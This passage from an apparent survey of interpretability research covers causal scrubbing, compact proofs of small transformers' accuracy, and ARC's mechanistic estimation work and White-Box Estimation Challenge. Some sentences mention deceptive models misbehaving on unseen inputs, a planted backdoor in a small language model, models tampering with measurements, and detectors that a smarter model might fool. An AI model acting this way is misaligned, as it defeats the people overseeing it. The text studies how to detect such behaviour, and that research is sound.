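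One transformer classified strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Redwood's researchers had already analyzed it by hand and believed that three heads determined the answer. Two of them checked that the string began with an open parenthesis and had equal numbers of each kind. The third, reading from the right, checked that the nesting depth never went below zero. When the researchers tested only this basic claim about the three heads, the scrubbed model recovered 93% of the performance. Adding an account of how the first two heads got their information lowered the score to 88%, adding one for the third head instead lowered it to 84%, and adding both lowered it to 72%. Each addition permitted more swaps, which exposed more mistakes in the explanation.

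The account of the third head initially scored only 77%. It assumed that an earlier head attended only to the parentheses from its own position onwards, but that head also gave some weight to those before it. Allowing for this raised the score to 84%. However, when the scrubbed network scored 72%, its loss was higher than that of a constant guess based on how often strings are balanced, because the network is usually very confident and its wrong answers therefore add a lot to the loss.

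Induction heads continue repeated text. After a passage that mentions "Mr. Dursley", they help a model complete "Mrs. Durs" with "ley". In the standard account, a head in the first layer marks each token (a word or piece of a word) with the token before it. The induction head, in the second layer, looks for an earlier token marked "urs", finds "ley" and copies it.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account on a two-layer model. The model's loss was 0.160 on text where induction was likely to help, and 0.213 when the induction heads ran on unrelated text. Scrubbed models are scored by the share of this 0.053 gap they recover. A head compares a query, which encodes what to match, with keys at earlier positions, then copies the corresponding values. Scrubbing only the query recovered 51% of the gap, scrubbing only the keys recovered 79%, and scrubbing only the values recovered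 90%. Scrubbing all three together recovered 35%.

The researchers then revised the account to allow for the average attention that first-layer heads give to the current token, which raised the score to 62%. Letting queries and keys depend on the last three tokens raised it to 76%, which suggests that the heads match longer fragments such as "D" followed by "urs". Some first-layer heads also spread their attention over every earlier copy of the current token. Leaving these heads and the previous-token head unscrubbed gave 91%, but didn't explain how they work. A more specific version, which treated the heads that attend to earlier copies as if they attended only to the current token, gave 86%.

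So the standard account was badly incomplete for this model, though its supporters already partly knew this. When asked to guess the first score, some of the researchers who had proposed the account got it roughly right.

Alexandre Variengien applied the method to a larger circuit that he and his colleagues had found in the language model GPT-2. The circuit completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". He didn't scrub the MLP layers, because the original study hadn't examined them. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, later called Redwood's results on this circuit mediocre.

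Shlegeris also came to regret thinking he knew how to interpret the scores. He would have taken 95% to mean that an explanation was basically correct, but he couldn't tell whether the lower scores meant "good enough" or "basically useless". In the toy example, 73% reflects a threshold that is off by one, but in a real network a similar score could mean that the explanation is missing a whole pathway. He suggested using the score to search for explanations, then judging them by whether they help with another task, such as fooling the network or telling two of its mechanisms apart.

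### False hypotheses that pass

*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* examines the method on small hand-built computations whose workings are known. The method worked as it should in one test, where the computation added four digits in a fixed order and the experimenters tried all 24 orders as hypotheses. The correct order had a loss of 0, and orders further from it had higher losses.

Causal scrubbing failed on a simpler case, in which the inputs are 00, 01, 10 and 11 and the correct answers are 0, 1, 1 and 0. The model always returns the first bit, so it is wrong half the time. Someone wrongly proposes that it returns the second bit. Scrubbing keeps the second bit and randomises the first, so the model now outputs a random bit. It is still wrong half the time, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the performance.

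The swaps improve some answers and worsen others, and these effects cancel out in the average. This can also happen to a model that does better than chance, such as one that adds a list of digits and a final +1 or −1 but always gets a total 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the final number doesn't matter. After scrubbing, the error is 0 a quarter of the time, 2 half the time and 4 a quarter of the time, so the average is still 2.

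Researchers can find such errors by examining the loss on each input. They could also let an opponent choose the worst permitted swap for each input, which would raise the error rate in the two-bit example from 0.5 to 1. Redwood Research proposed a related check, in which an opponent makes the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the score most. But a worst-case score gives less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

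A hypothesis can also be too coarse. If a model computes whether 1/x < 1/y, the hypothesis that it computes whether x > y passes on the digits 1 to 9 because the two tests always agree there, although they disagree for x = 2 and y = −1. A perfect score therefore gives no assurance about inputs outside the dataset, where we would expect a deceptive model to misbehave.

Another objection is that causal scrubbing can take a lot of computation. It draws separate inputs for each path through the hypothesis, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the hypothesis's size. If every node has two important inputs, a hypothesis 20 steps deep has about a million paths. Even the final parenthesis hypothesis combined up to 51 inputs to produce one answer. The method also can't test a claim about a property that only one input in the dataset has.

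### Causal scrubbing and heuristic explanations

ARC thought causal scrubbing might be able to replace heuristic explanations in its plan for detecting anomalies, and expected the two approaches to meet similar difficulties. Both treat quantities as independent by default. Suppose a network multiplies X by Y, and a hypothesis allows X and Y to come from separate inputs. After scrubbing, the average product is E[X]E[Y], which is also the estimate given by the presumption of independence.

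But a heuristic estimator would deduce the average from the network's weights, while causal scrubbing estimates it by running the network on sampled inputs. Causal scrubbing is therefore not mechanistic in ARC's sense, and it can miss rare failures just as ordinary testing can.

Causal scrubbing and ARC's heuristic arguments both treat whatever an explanation leaves out as unstructured. Causal scrubbing scrambles the omitted parts, so leaving out something important usually lowers the score, but there is no penalty for including too much. The hypothesis that everything matters allows no scrambling, so it scores 100% without explaining anything. ARC's surprise accounting would penalise this hypothesis because it counts every bit of an explanation against it.

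Neither causal scrubbing nor heuristic argument reliably rejects false claims. Ignoring a correlation can make a scrubbed network look better than it should, just as a one-sided selection of true arguments can skew a heuristic estimate. Redwood Research saw this as a consequence of reasoning that stays open to revision, not as a flaw specific to its method. ARC hopes to build an estimator that meets a stricter standard.

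Finding explanations automatically is hard for both approaches. Redwood's researchers could search for important parts by swapping the activations of one part at a time, keeping the parts that affected performance most, and repeating this further back in the network. Causal scrubbing also inspired ACDC, which automatically looks for the connections a behaviour needs. It can find a circuit without a prior hypothesis, but it doesn't label what the parts compute. ARC hoped to learn features and use them to work backwards through the model, but thought there was a good chance that no plan for finding explanations would work.

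The two approaches differ less than one might expect in how much they rely on human understanding. Much of Redwood's interest in causal scrubbing came from uses in which a program would manipulate explanations that nobody understood. This is close to ARC's own aim, and it makes causal scrubbing unusual among circuit analysis methods.

### Causal abstraction and later tests

The main alternative to causal scrubbing is causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method's theory for neural networks, building on work that began several years earlier. As in causal scrubbing, the researcher proposes a simple algorithm and matches its variables to parts of the network, but then makes corresponding changes in both and compares their outputs.

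In the three-number example, the network outputs 0 for (2, 1, 0). The researcher replaces A's activation with the one from (6, 1, 0) and sets the matching variable in the algorithm to "true". The algorithm now outputs 1, and the network should too. Causal scrubbing would never make this change, because it makes only swaps that should preserve the answer. Geiger and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing uses the proposed algorithm to select inputs and never intervenes on the algorithm itself.

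Causal abstraction rejects the false two-bit hypothesis, since the proposed algorithm and the model give different outputs on 01 and 10. Causal scrubbing is stricter in another respect, because it can give each path its own input and so test combinations of activations that the usual causal abstraction experiments don't produce. Each method accepts some hypotheses that the other rejects, and it is unclear how often this matters in trained networks.

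Causal abstraction also has a partly automatic search method, distributed alignment search, which rotates a layer's activation space until particular directions behave like the algorithm's variables. The method can find a variable spread over many neurons, but someone still has to supply the algorithm.

Many circuit studies use a lighter test than either method. They ablate everything outside the proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour persists. This shows whether the circuit is sufficient, but not whether the researcher has correctly described what its parts do. The test also works when the parts are sparse autoencoder features instead of attention heads.

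*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* adds formal statistical tests, including one for whether a circuit contains unnecessary connections. One published circuit passed that test. Removing 20% of the connections from two others had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

Researchers have not agreed on a standard for evaluating explanations with these methods. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) says that most interpretability studies still use ad hoc evaluations and lack shared theoretical foundations. The 2025 theory restates causal scrubbing, activation patching and sparse autoencoders in terms of causal abstraction. This makes the methods easier to compare, but it doesn't establish how high an explanation must score to be accepted.

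Shlegeris still considers Redwood's score the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. He thinks few people have built on it because nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy model, and he doesn't expect anyone to. Redwood stopped its interpretability research a few months after these experiments, partly because of their results. Shlegeris now recommends that researchers who work with a model's internals skip faithfulness scores and measure performance on practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements used to judge it.

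## Compact proofs of a small transformer's accuracy

Causal scrubbing scrambles whatever an explanation leaves out, whereas a proof has to assume the worst about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) reverse-engineered a small transformer by hand and used what they learned to prove lower bounds on its accuracy. ARC funded the project, and Christiano advised it throughout. An ARC visitor then wrote a heuristic explanation for the same kind of network, which makes this project the clearest case of circuit analysis contributing to ARC's theory.

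Each proof combines a program that computes a number from a network's weights with a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular network therefore proves a lower bound on its accuracy. The argument is short, so the proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

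### A network that picks the largest number

The network takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 as input and should output the largest. It is a transformer with one layer, one attention head, and none of the MLP layers (blocks of ordinary neurons) that most transformers have. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random seeds, and the copies averaged 99.92% accuracy.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* splits the transformer's computation into three paths, following Anthropic's 2021 paper *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The QK circuit determines how much the last position attends to each number. The OV circuit determines how an attended number affects the output. The direct path runs from the last number to the output, bypassing attention.

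In the trained networks, the attention a number gets rises steadily with its size, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and hardly depends on the last number. Given 10, 62, 20 and 60, 62 gets about 12 times as much attention as 60, and roughly 92% of the total. The OV circuit then copies the attended number to the output. This copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only one input in 7,000. The direct path contributes almost nothing.

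### From brute force to shorter proofs

The trivial proof states that the accuracy is at least 0%, which takes no computation. At the other extreme, the brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and gets the exact accuracy. Gross and colleagues devised 102 strategies: brute force, a "cubic" proof, and 100 variants of a shorter "sub-cubic" proof. These are the average results over the 151 networks:

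| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with cruder handling of sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof uses the three-path split. Attention takes a weighted average, so if the network is right on certain simple inputs, it must also be right on mixtures of them. Each simple input has the same largest number and last number as the mixture, and at most one other value. To cover 10, 62, 20, 60, the proof checks inputs such as 10, 62, 10, 60 and 20, 62, 20, 60. It assumes the least favourable order, which weakens the guarantee only slightly because position has little effect in these networks. The work grows with the cube of the number of possible values, and here it is about 4 million times less than brute force requires.

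A sub-cubic proof can't check every combination of three numbers, so it relies on the finding that numbers well below the largest get little attention. It groups these numbers together and assumes that the OV circuit's output for each of them is as bad as its output for the worst one.

The last row of the table shows how much the guarantee depends on the details of the proof. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y can be anything from 0 to 63. The total is always 0. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gives a lower bound of −63, because it lets y be 0 in the first part and 63 in the second. Gross and colleagues reduced such errors by moving the average contribution of one part into the other before taking worst cases. This doubled the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

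Compact proofs save more computation as the number of inputs grows. For networks that pick the largest of twenty numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees 88.4% accuracy on average.

Gross and colleagues also measured how much understanding each proof uses, by counting the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour. Brute force leaves about a billion, one for each possible answer to each input. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000 and the sub-cubic proof about 8,000. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter for networks that fitted the analysis better. For one type of proof, the QK circuit's closeness to its expected simple form accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

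ARC compares proof length and tightness to the two terms of surprise accounting. Those terms are both measured in bits, but proof length is measured in operations and tightness in percentage points of accuracy, and the proofs don't determine how to weigh one against the other.

### Why the guarantees loosen

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices together. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, which left remainders that look like noise. Multiplying the remainders out would show how much they matter, but this is the computation that a shorter proof is trying to avoid. It has to bound their combined effect instead. For one network, they compared several ways of bounding how far the remainders could change the difference between two numbers' attention scores:

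| Method | Largest change allowed for |
|---|---|
| Multiply the remainders and look | 1.85 |
| Multiply them, then apply a general bound to the result | 10.7 |
| Bound each remainder separately, then multiply the bounds | 43 |
| The same, with a bound that is cheaper to compute | 2,732 |

On this scale, raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 7. The actual error is therefore too small to make the network prefer a number to the next larger one. A possible error of 43 could make it prefer a number to one that is six larger. The last bound exceeds the difference in score between 0 and 63, which is about 440, so a proof that used it would guarantee nothing. Gross and colleagues found a shortcut that gives a tighter bound and still avoids multiplying the matrices, but the proofs that used it on the QK circuit guaranteed an accuracy of only about 32%.

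They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors fail to build up. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with typical-case guarantees, citing ARC's 2022 paper on heuristic arguments for this. In the slides *guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability*, Gross also lists heuristic arguments as a possible remedy for noise, and asks whether anyone even wants an explanation of it. Slides hosted by the Topos Institute (2024) add two alternatives, fine-tuning the network and sampling.

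A failure to shorten a proof can also reveal a gap in understanding. Gross and colleagues could not bound the OV circuit without multiplying out its matrices, partly because they didn't know how it copies 64 numbers through only 32 dimensions. They acknowledge that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the network.

### A heuristic estimate for the same design

Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, replaced the worst cases with independence assumptions. Wu, who was visiting ARC, studied a network of the same design that picks the largest of ten numbers. The method works through the network as follows:

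1. Fix the largest number and the last number, and compute from the weights how the attention scores are distributed.
2. Convert the scores into shares of attention, treating the scores of different positions as independent.
3. Combine the shares with the OV circuit's effects to estimate the distribution of each possible answer's score, again assuming independence.
4. Estimate the probability that the network assigns to the right answer, and average over all the possible largest numbers.

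The method stores each distribution as ten values: the average of its lowest tenth, the average of its next tenth and so on. To add two quantities, it adds each value of one to each value of the other, sorts the 100 sums and averages each successive group of ten to get ten values again. With one value instead of ten, this would be mean propagation.

| | Cubic proof, ten numbers | Wu's estimator, ten numbers |
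|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Share of inputs answered correctly | Average probability given to the right answer, when all ten numbers differ |
| Result | At least 91.4% | 99.992% |
| True value | 99.88% | 99.990% |

The results use different measures, so each should be compared only with its own true value. Wu's estimate is much closer, but it comes with no guarantee. The network is also nearly perfect, so a guess of 100% would have been off by only 0.01 percentage points. Wu therefore tested 100 copies of the network with random noise added to their weights, and the estimates for these were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average.

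ARC says the estimator roughly mirrors the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. The estimator borrows directly from circuit analysis, because it uses the same matrices for the QK and OV circuits, and without that split Wu would have had no intermediate quantities to treat as independent. Wu did not do the surprise accounting but strongly suspected that the argument used more bits than ARC's theory allows. The estimator also had no version for a single input, which anomaly detection would need.

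### Permutations and modular addition

The same approach soon helped to settle a disagreement between two teams of circuit analysts. Both had studied small networks that take two permutations, or rearrangements, of a set of objects and output the result of doing one after the other. One team concluded that the networks multiply matrices that represent the permutations, and the other that the neurons sort permutations into classes called cosets, for instance by where each permutation sends a particular object.

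In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure both teams had missed. Each neuron's weights come from a small set of vectors that the permutations shuffle among themselves, as the symmetries of a tetrahedron shuffle its corners. An idealised network with exactly this structure treats all inputs alike, so testing it on one input is enough. The proof then bounds how much the real network differs from the idealised one.

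Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 networks on the 120 permutations of five objects. Their proof took 0.75 seconds, against 2.20 for brute force, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. The average guarantee was only 50.4%, because the proof guaranteed nothing for about half of them. When the researchers inspected the networks, they found that a different 45 did not fit their explanation. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%.

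A proof based on the coset explanation gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network. Earlier intervention experiments had given results consistent with that explanation, but Wu, Jaburi and colleagues got similar results on a network where it could not be true. The proofs were the more demanding test. However, a bound of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, because whoever wrote the proof may have assumed worse cases than necessary.

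Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, turned to the MLP layer, which the original network lacked. Their network adds two numbers a and b and keeps the remainder after division by 59. It represents numbers as angles, like positions on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had described what goes into the MLP layer and what comes out, but not how its neurons produce the result. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral:

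∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π, c is a possible answer and w is one of a few frequencies. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under the curve. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer, so the network can choose the answer with the highest total.

In the network Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the neurons' sum differs from the integral by 3% to 5%. They use their explanation to prove, without going through all the inputs, that the error is at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. This bounds the layer's numerical error, not how often the network is right. The bound is loose because some rectangles overlap and others leave gaps, and they don't know how to efficiently calculate how much these errors cancel.

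### Writing the proofs automatically

People wrote all these proofs by hand, one task at a time. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how a program could, in principle, write them using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the activations of several layers from a single list of features. At each layer, the proof multiplies the error so far by the most that layer could stretch it, then adds the layer's new error. If each of ten layers could double an error, an error from the start could grow about a thousandfold.

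For a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the bound is informative within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. The error term was more useful than the bound. It is large when several features act on the same neuron, so it measures how strongly features interact. In a version of the model with a planted backdoor, the trigger and some of the malicious output showed unusually strong interactions, although the crosscoder had not been trained on triggered text. The error term may therefore be useful for mechanistic anomaly detection, though the evidence so far comes from one planted behaviour in a very small language model.

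*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is part of a parallel line of work that uses existing neural network verification tools to discover circuits with provable guarantees. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that both this approach and compact proofs are still limited to small models because the proof techniques are hard to scale. Compact proofs may be more useful for judging explanations than for certifying large models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes them as a way to score any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity, regardless of how researchers found it.

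### What should replace proof?

Vaintrob called the compact-proofs paper excellent but denied that it supports ARC's programme in particular. He argued that if proof is too strict, the natural way to relax it is to do interpretability more generally, with whatever concepts suit each network, and that nothing in the proofs shows the right concepts will come from a theory of independence assumptions. He considered surprise accounting a good way to measure an existing explanation, but said it doesn't show how heuristic arguments would produce a better one.

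Hilton replied, without claiming to rebut this fully, that ARC was working on toy systems to turn interpretability's "stories" into semi-formal heuristic explanations, and he gave Wu's estimator as an early example. The aim was to learn from putting ARC's ideas into practice, and more ambitious work of the same kind was under way. Wu's draft partly answers Vaintrob, since it gets a close estimate where the proofs become loose. But Wu chose the steps by hand for a network whose circuits people already understood, so Vaintrob's question about where explanations come from remained open.

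## Estimating a network's behaviour without running it

ARC had produced estimates like Wu's for several years without a benchmark for how good they needed to be. In 2025 it decided that an estimate deduced from a network's weights should be at least as accurate as one obtained by running the network on random inputs for the same amount of computing time. ARC could then measure progress without first defining a good explanation, because a proof or an experiment can show whether a method does at least as well as sampling.

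ARC wants to estimate a network's behaviour without running it as part of a plan for preventing catastrophes. Developers build a detector C that outputs 1 if the output of a model M is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. They then search for kinds of input that make catastrophes likely, and train M to make catastrophes rare. Both steps require the average of C(M(x)) over a distribution of inputs x, which is the probability of a catastrophe. When catastrophes are rare, estimating this probability by sampling takes far too long. The plan also needs a detector that a smarter model can't fool, which ARC treats as a separate problem.

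### The matching sampling principle

A network's average output can be estimated by running it on N random inputs and averaging the results. The expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. ARC writes ε² for 1/N, so ε = 0.01 means 10,000 runs. With that many runs, if the output is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the estimate is typically off by half a percentage point.

According to the matching sampling principle, every architecture M has an estimator G that can do as well as this for any weights θ, if it receives suitable advice π. The advice may be about as long as the list of weights, but not much longer. For every ε, the estimator must meet three conditions:

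1. It runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), which is how long sampling would take, up to a constant factor.
2. Its squared error is no larger than sampling's, on average over a random context c:

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

3. It is mechanistic.

The context c stops the advice from simply stating the answer. In ARC's first version, the network had a single input x, so the advice could contain the average output and the estimator could repeat it. In the final version, the network takes both x and c as input, and the estimator has to give the average output over x for whichever c it receives. If c is 100 bits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰ such averages, far too many to list, so the advice has to describe the network in a way that helps with nearly all of them.

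ARC believes this because, by the no-coincidence principle, a surprising average must have a cause. For example, a simple heuristic might predict that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, when it actually does so 49% of the time. Sampling can detect the difference after about 10,000 runs. The cause might be that several gates share inputs, in which case the advice can describe the correlation. Or it might be that only ten input bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to produce a 1. That figure has no further explanation, so the advice lists the ten bits and the estimator checks the combinations.

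If the estimator has time to check only 512 inputs, it assumes that half of the rest produce ones and half produce zeros. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. The advantage is small because the behaviour is mostly random, which is why ARC asks only that an estimator match the accuracy of random sampling in general. ARC expects a much larger advantage on trained networks, which have more structure.

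The estimator is allowed to trust its advice without checking it. In 2022, the main open problem for Christiano and colleagues was finding an estimator that misleading arguments couldn't fool. ARC now thinks such an estimator is unnecessary if the developers produce the advice themselves during training. Some true advice would also be hard to check. For example, if someone tried a million sets of weights and kept the one with the strangest average output, a record of the search would explain that average, but the weights alone might not.

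### What "mechanistic" rules out

The third condition remains informal. If a network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs checked out of 2ⁿ, sampling gives an estimated average output of 1. A mechanistic estimator that assumes 0 for the unchecked inputs gives 100/2ⁿ, or about 0.0001 for n = 20. If the network does always output 1, the mechanistic estimate is badly wrong until the advice includes the reason it does so.

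Caution works better in ARC's example from number theory. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 1,000 randomly chosen numbers have a total score of −20, a sampler estimates −0.02. A mechanistic estimator treats the unchecked numbers as fair coin flips and estimates −20/2³⁰, which is nearly zero and much closer to the true average.

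As the example shows, a mechanistic estimator may examine randomly chosen cases, so long as it doesn't generalise from them. The same applies to the network's parts. If two neurons were correlated on 100 samples, the estimator can't treat them as correlated in general from that alone. ARC thinks this could help with deceptive alignment, because the method never assumes that the model, or any part of it, will keep behaving as it did when observed.

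### Estimating very rare outputs

Knowledge of a network's structure could save an enormous amount of sampling. In ARC's example, the catastrophe detector outputs 1 only if three separate conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. If the conditions are independent, a catastrophe has probability

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about 3 million.

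Three million runs would show each condition only about once, so the estimate would be rough. The assumption of independence matters more. If the second and third conditions held in one out of every thousand cases where the first did, the true probability would be 10⁻⁹, a billion times higher, and nothing in the 3 million runs would probably look unusual. Independence therefore has to be established by analysing the network. Even then, the example isn't fully mechanistic, since each condition's probability is still estimated by sampling.

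ARC calls this problem low probability estimation and had worked on it before 2025. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways of estimating how often small transformer language models would choose a particular rare token. One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that lead to the token and samples them more often than they naturally occur. It then corrects for this by giving those inputs less weight, so an input made 1,000 times more common counts for a thousandth as much. The other approach, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to its output scores, and calculates how often that distribution would give the rare token the highest score.

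Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by activation extrapolation and then ordinary sampling. This result was useful in practice but awkward for ARC, because importance sampling depends on finding inputs that produce the behaviour. That may be impossible if a model misbehaves only in situations that its developers can't construct.

### Networks with random weights

ARC began testing the matching sampling principle on problems with no learned parameters, where the estimator needs no advice. The first problem is to estimate what fraction of all directions in a high-dimensional space lie within 90 degrees of every one of k randomly chosen directions. Each of the k directions sets one requirement, and ARC's method adds these one at a time. After each, it approximates the function "every requirement so far is met" by a simple polynomial, whose average it can calculate exactly. *Mechanistic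 estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) applies related methods to random logical formulas and to the permanents of random matrices.

The 2026 paper by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues deals with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks made only of layers of ordinary neurons. Their algorithm, a refined form of cumulant propagation, can track correlations among larger groups of neurons when given more compute. By ARC's rule of thumb, tracking groups of three in a layer of 256 neurons is justified once sampling would use more than 256³ runs, or about 17 million.

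In a network with n neurons per layer, one run takes about n² operations per layer, so sampling to an error of ε takes time proportional to n²/ε². The best new algorithm reaches a similar error in time proportional to n/ε², which is n times faster if constant factors are ignored. The guarantee holds for networks of fixed depth and for accuracy targets that sampling would need at least about n² samples to reach.

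Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The best algorithms beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes matched its error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They often took longer to run, however, because nobody had optimised them for the hardware.

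The advantage was even greater for rare events. Sampling a million inputs reveals almost nothing about an event with a probability of 1 in 100 million. ARC's algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities that low to within 30%, using about the same amount of arithmetic.

The algorithm's main weakness is depth. The compute it needs grows faster with depth than the compute sampling needs, and ARC doesn't know how to match sampling when a network's depth increases in proportion to its width.

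### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In mid-2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd invited outsiders to write programs that did better. Each program received the weights of a random MLP and estimated the average activation of each neuron in the network's last layer. Contestants could use any method and as much help from language models as they liked. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC strongly predicted that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely.

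AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* sets out the scoring. A program's score on a network is its squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget it used, down to a minimum share, and lower scores are better. The budget counts arithmetic operations, so faster hardware gives no advantage. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* give the details of each round:

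| Round | Neurons per layer | Layers | Operations allowed per network | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | – |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | $100,000 |

In every round, the compute budget was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. Most of the prize money was for the best scores, including first prizes of $25,000 and $50,000. ARC also set aside $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 for the best algorithmic idea. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour mechanistic methods over ones that rely heavily on sampling.

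Phase 1 went against ARC's prediction. AIcrowd reported that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. Many contestants replaced random inputs with carefully spaced ones. This technique relies on the networks having no constant terms, which means that doubling an input doubles the output. The average then splits into the average length of an input, which is a known constant, and an average over directions. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used the same set of directions for every network and scored 4.2 times better than random sampling.

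skibidi toilet (2026), in *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator*, combined this kind of sampling with facts read from the weights. The program ran each network on 66,048 directions, arranged in opposite pairs so that the average of any polynomial of degree 5 or less comes out exactly right. It also used exact formulas for the first layer's means and the second layer's variances, which stopped early errors from growing through the remaining layers. Its squared error was 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ with 41% of the budget. On networks of this shape, skibidi toilet found that ARC's cumulant method had an error of 7.2 × 10⁻⁶, about 28 times as large, even with three times the whole budget.

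The most successful mechanistic entry that anyone described, from *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*, kept ARC's method but changed how it compresses the correlations at each layer. It scored about 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, which the team said was not a great result. The team's other entry scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸. It sampled carefully spaced directions, calculated from the weights what the ninth layer's averages should be, and used the difference between these and the sampled averages to correct the final answer. jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, reports that this correction reduced the squared error by 17.6%.

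jamesrahenry also relays Team Puffi's measurements of how errors grow with depth. When the cumulant method tracked groups of up to three neurons, doubling the depth multiplied the squared error by about 6.5. With groups of up to four, it multiplied the error by about 17. Tracking more correlations is therefore no cure for depth, although Team Puffi's compressed version reduced the factor to about 4.6.

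These results come from the public leaderboard and from contestants who published their methods, which many didn't do. One contestant, cited in *A technique census of Phase 1*, found 864 submissions with better scores than their own, nearly all undocumented. The organisers also removed two leading entries whose accuracy no published technique could explain. Prizes depend on a rerun with networks that contestants haven't seen, so the public scores don't determine who won.

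For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to give cumulant methods a better chance. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry that took three-quarters of its estimate from a covariance calculation and a quarter from sampling, which reduced its baseline's error by about 25%. Another team built on ARC's method for tracking groups of three and reported an error more than ten times lower on the same 100 public networks. Reading the weights seems to work well in networks of this shape. At 32 layers, the published entries used the weights mainly to improve on sampling. Nobody has published an algorithm that confirms ARC's prediction at that depth, but the prediction is about the best possible algorithm, so these results don't refute it.

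### A stronger conjecture fails

ARC had meanwhile tried to prove that mechanistic estimates can always do slightly better than sampling. After m runs, sampling's squared error is proportional to 1/m, and the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always keeps the corresponding sum finite, which requires its error to fall a little faster than 1/m. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) presents estimators that achieve this for several problems, including random logical formulas. Just before the paper was due to be published, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. ARC checked the counterexample with the proof checker Lean.

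The matching sampling principle could still be true, since it only requires mechanistic estimators to do as well as random sampling. But ARC had hoped to use the stronger property, beating random sampling, as a formal substitute for the word "mechanistic". Researchers, or AI systems working for them, could then have searched for estimators with that property without having to judge whether each one was mechanistic. Even if the conjecture had been true, the substitute would have been imperfect, because carefully spaced sampling of the kind used in the contest often beats random sampling too. Hilton and colleagues say the result makes them slightly less optimistic about ARC's agenda overall. They think spending a person-year on the conjecture was a strategic mistake, since they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving it.

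### Why trained networks are harder

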